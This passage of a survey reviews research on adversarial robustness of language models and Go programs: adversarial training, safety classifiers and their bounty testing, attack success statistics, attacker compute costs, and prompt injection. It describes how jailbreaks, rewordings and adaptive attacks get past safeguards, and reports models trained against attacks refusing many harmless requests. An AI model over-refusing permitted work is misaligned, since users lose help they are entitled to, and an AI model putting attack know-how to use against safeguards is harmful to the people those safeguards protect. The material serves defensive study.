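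*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation of why adversarial training on embeddings also protects against text attacks. It proves that, for a simplified transformer, an upper bound on the damage from these attacks shrinks as training allows larger changes to the embeddings.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also attacked the numbers inside the network during training, at four layers. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the most successful of their six attacks worked 48.8% of the time before this training and 6.8% afterwards. The success rate of a gradient-guided search fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. The model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it answered 99.8% of harmless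 requests. The researchers could still find working jailbreaks by hand.

Models trained in this way can withstand an elaborate computed attack but still answer a harmful request that has simply been reworded. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that contain only a few of the ways a person might phrase such a request. They used a text generator that starts from a harmful answer and produces prompts likely to lead to it. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 most effective, and trained on embedding attacks around those. They report much higher robustness than earlier methods. Training on generated images had similarly improved robustness on CIFAR-10.

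They also prove that the method works if the generator is good enough. Let M be the largest possible loss under attack, and let ε be the average total variation distance between the generated prompts and the real prompts that go with the same answer. The average loss under attack on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the average on real ones. For an ε of 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 0.1M. Nobody can measure this distance for everything people might write, so the theorem is a reason to build better generators but not a guarantee for any actual model.

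Adversarial training often makes language models refuse too much, much as it lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story". Most harmful requests in its training data were commands, so it had partly learned to refuse commands. Common benchmarks did not reveal the problem because they did not present their questions in chat format. *CHASE* (2026) describes a model trained against attacks that a second model discovered by trial and error. The trained model withstood a broader range of attacks than models trained on fixed templates, but refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language or involved games and stories.

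### Model size and computing power

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven language models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and finds that size does not predict robustness. The models' robustness ranking also changes with the definition of a successful attack.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covered a much wider range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. They worked mostly on text classification, where it is easy to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. In judging film reviews, the smallest model in one family was fooled by almost every attack, and the largest by less than 20% of them. In detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than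 one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more training examples and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total.

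The attacker can also use more computation. At every model size in the study, the attacker's success rate rose when both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. Their comparison of growth rates leaves out that a developer trains a model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to repeat the computation for every text. Real attackers can avoid much of that repetition if they find a method that works on many requests.

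### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a safeguard of the second kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, used a language model to generate examples from it, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

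Researchers offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and, by the researchers' estimate, spent more than 3,000 hours. No submission got the model to answer all ten questions even half as fully as a model without safeguards would. The protected model, a prototype, also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

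A later version was far more practical, refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and adding 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests with thousands of jailbreak attempts, it lowered the success rate from 86% to under 5%. However, the thousands of hours of human testing in the bounty programme were spent on the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people test more practical systems. They replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt, then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed. In the final design, a simple formula screens traffic using numbers that the protected model already computes, and sends about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. Ball and colleagues had recommended this kind of access to a model's internal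 workings because their theorem about weak filters does not cover it.

In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. The last column gives the amount of computation each system uses, as a percentage of the first system's.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
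|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Internal monitor, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but whether it is more robust is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If it had been no more robust than the first system, there would still have been about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found such an attack on the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and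 automated tools.

An attack that gets past a classifier may also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of a type that had worked on the first system, the protected model's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other.

Few published defences have gone through so much testing. In a 2025 re-evaluation by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, adaptive attacks defeated 12 language-model defences whose developers had reported almost no failures (cited in Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, *Risk Under Pressure*, 2026).

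### Go programs

A program that plays the board game Go should be easier to defend than a chatbot, because an opponent can make only legal moves and the best programs play far better than any person. Go is also a finite game, so a strategy that no opponent can exploit must exist. Any difficulty in achieving robust play therefore cannot be due to an impossibility theorem.

The attacking program in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, although amateurs can beat the attacker. It exploits KataGo's poor judgement of stones arranged in a ring. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and KataGo soon became immune to this attacker. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a defended version of KataGo.

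In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was the KataGo developer's extra training, which had more than doubled by then. The second alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's network design was at fault. The table shows how often the new attackers won. A Go program plays better when it searches more before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 search steps.

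| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training, first attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training, second attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training these attackers often took little computation. Training the one that won 91% of its games took 6% as much as training KataGo. The attackers in the third and fourth rows took less than 5% and 26% as much as their opponent.

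The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against an opponent using 512 search steps won only 4% when the opponent used 4,096. After each round of alternating training, the defender also beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95% of games. But this training did not generalise, and attacks using slightly different rings of stones still worked. People see little difference between these variants and easily learn to handle them.

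Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so training on enough different attacks might produce a robust program. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The 2022 paper had suggested that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. Doubling the amount of training did not achieve this, though doubling is a modest test of the idea.

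### Repeated attempts

How much an imperfect defence is worth depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Sharma and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.5% when they replayed a sample of their testers' prompts against a system with both classifiers, compared with about 14% without classifiers. If each attempt succeeds independently at the 0.5% rate, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% in 10 attempts and 99.3% in 1,000. Halving the rate to 0.25% would lower the chance over 1,000 attempts only to 92%, so limiting attempts can protect more against a patient attacker than improving the classifier.

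Detection has a similar effect. Suppose the provider permanently excludes the attacker with probability d after each failed attempt. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

p / (p + (1 − p)·d)

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before being banned, even with no limit on attempts. If the chance of a ban is only 1%, the attacker's chance rises to one in three. Attackers can open new accounts, so the protection depends on how hard those are to obtain. Neither bans nor limits on attempts protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can run it privately.

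Real attempts are not independent. If a classifier always blocks a certain request, repeating it achieves nothing and the formula overstates the danger. The formula understates the danger if the attacker learns from each failure. A method that succeeds once may also work immediately for other requests and other people, so developers need to find and repair weaknesses quickly.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

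Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defence need not be perfectly robust if breaking it takes too many resources for realistic attackers. Security engineers already rate other systems by the effort needed to break them. Language-model tests usually report the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of tries. With a limit of ten tries, this measure rates a model that fails on the tenth as no safer than one that fails on the first.

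They therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack uses. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and an attack may also have to compute gradients, run a second model that rewrites the prompt, and run a judge that checks each answer. A risk–compute curve plots the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent. One summary of the curve is the computation at which half the requests have succeeded.

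The table gives this figure for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, in trillions of operations per request. The percentage in brackets is the share of requests that succeeded within ten tries.

| Model size | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting by a second model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| 3 billion parameters | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
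| 7 billion parameters | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

The templates succeed at almost the same rate on all three models. But attacking the largest model takes nearly three times as much computation as attacking the smallest when using templates, and 20 times as much when using a gradient-guided search. The judge adds about the same amount of computation whichever model is attacked, so the difference between models is smaller when the attack itself needs little computation.

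Later stages of training did not always make models harder to attack. In a family of models called Tulu 3, protection was best after the first stage following basic training, when templates succeeded on 50% of requests. After two further stages, they succeeded on 90%. A version of Qwen3 was harder to attack by rewriting or with templates after dedicated safety training, but the success rate of a gradient-guided search rose from 36% to 67% of requests.

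Counting computation makes attacks easier to compare, but none of these models is expensive to attack. A leading data-centre chip performs four hundred trillion operations in about a second, so an attacker would hardly notice a twentyfold increase. Skilled labour and the risk of detection can deter an attacker much more than the price of computing, so a full measure of robustness would have to include them. Testers of Anthropic's final classifier system, for example, needed about 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability.

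### What attackers need

Much of the research on image classifiers assumes an attacker who must make changes too small to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers face this restriction. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match wants to escape automatic detection, but can make obvious changes to the picture because viewers will tolerate them. A malware author has to keep the program working but doesn't have to keep it similar to an earlier version. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most papers on defences against small changes study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern.

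Later work on language models supports them. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that ready-made templates needed less computation than gradient-guided search on every model they compared directly, except those on which the search never succeeded on as many as half the requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings defeat models that withstand computed attacks. The argument makes the concentration theorems and the defences equally less important in practice, since both concern small changes. The defences are still useful because, as Carlini and colleagues argued, an attacker with more freedom can still use small changes.

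For the most severe kinds of misuse, people disagree about how many successes an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise would need detailed, correct answers to many questions to build a weapon, and could not tell which answers were wrong. In an illustrative calculation based on their most successful tester, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step process is about 0.6%.

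Others consider one success enough. Howe and colleagues warn that a single sufficiently powerful jailbroken model in the wrong hands could be catastrophic. The ten-step calculation also assumes that each answer requires a separate attempt that might fail, but a single universal jailbreak unlocks most of the answers. An expert who lacks only one piece of information may need only one answer. The calculation is therefore most convincing for an amateur who has to work alone, and much less so for a skilled group or anyone who can get a working method from somebody else.

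### Prompt injection and held-back releases

People who sell and study AI agents do not expect to stop every prompt injection. Mick McNeil, the head of a company that sells agents, said, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, December 2026). Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, June 2026). Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, write that no jailbreak defence is perfectly robust.

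These are judgements, not proofs, about how well current technology can catch attacks. An agent that cannot send money or private data after reading a stranger's email is safe from some injections even if nobody catches them. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications puts prompt injection first, but Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports few incidents so far. Incidents could become more common as people give agents control of more valuable things.

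A developer can also withhold a model until its defences are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them. He also argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Withholding a model can be a reasonable protection against misuse too. An attacker can do more with each successful attack on a more capable model, so a failure rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next.
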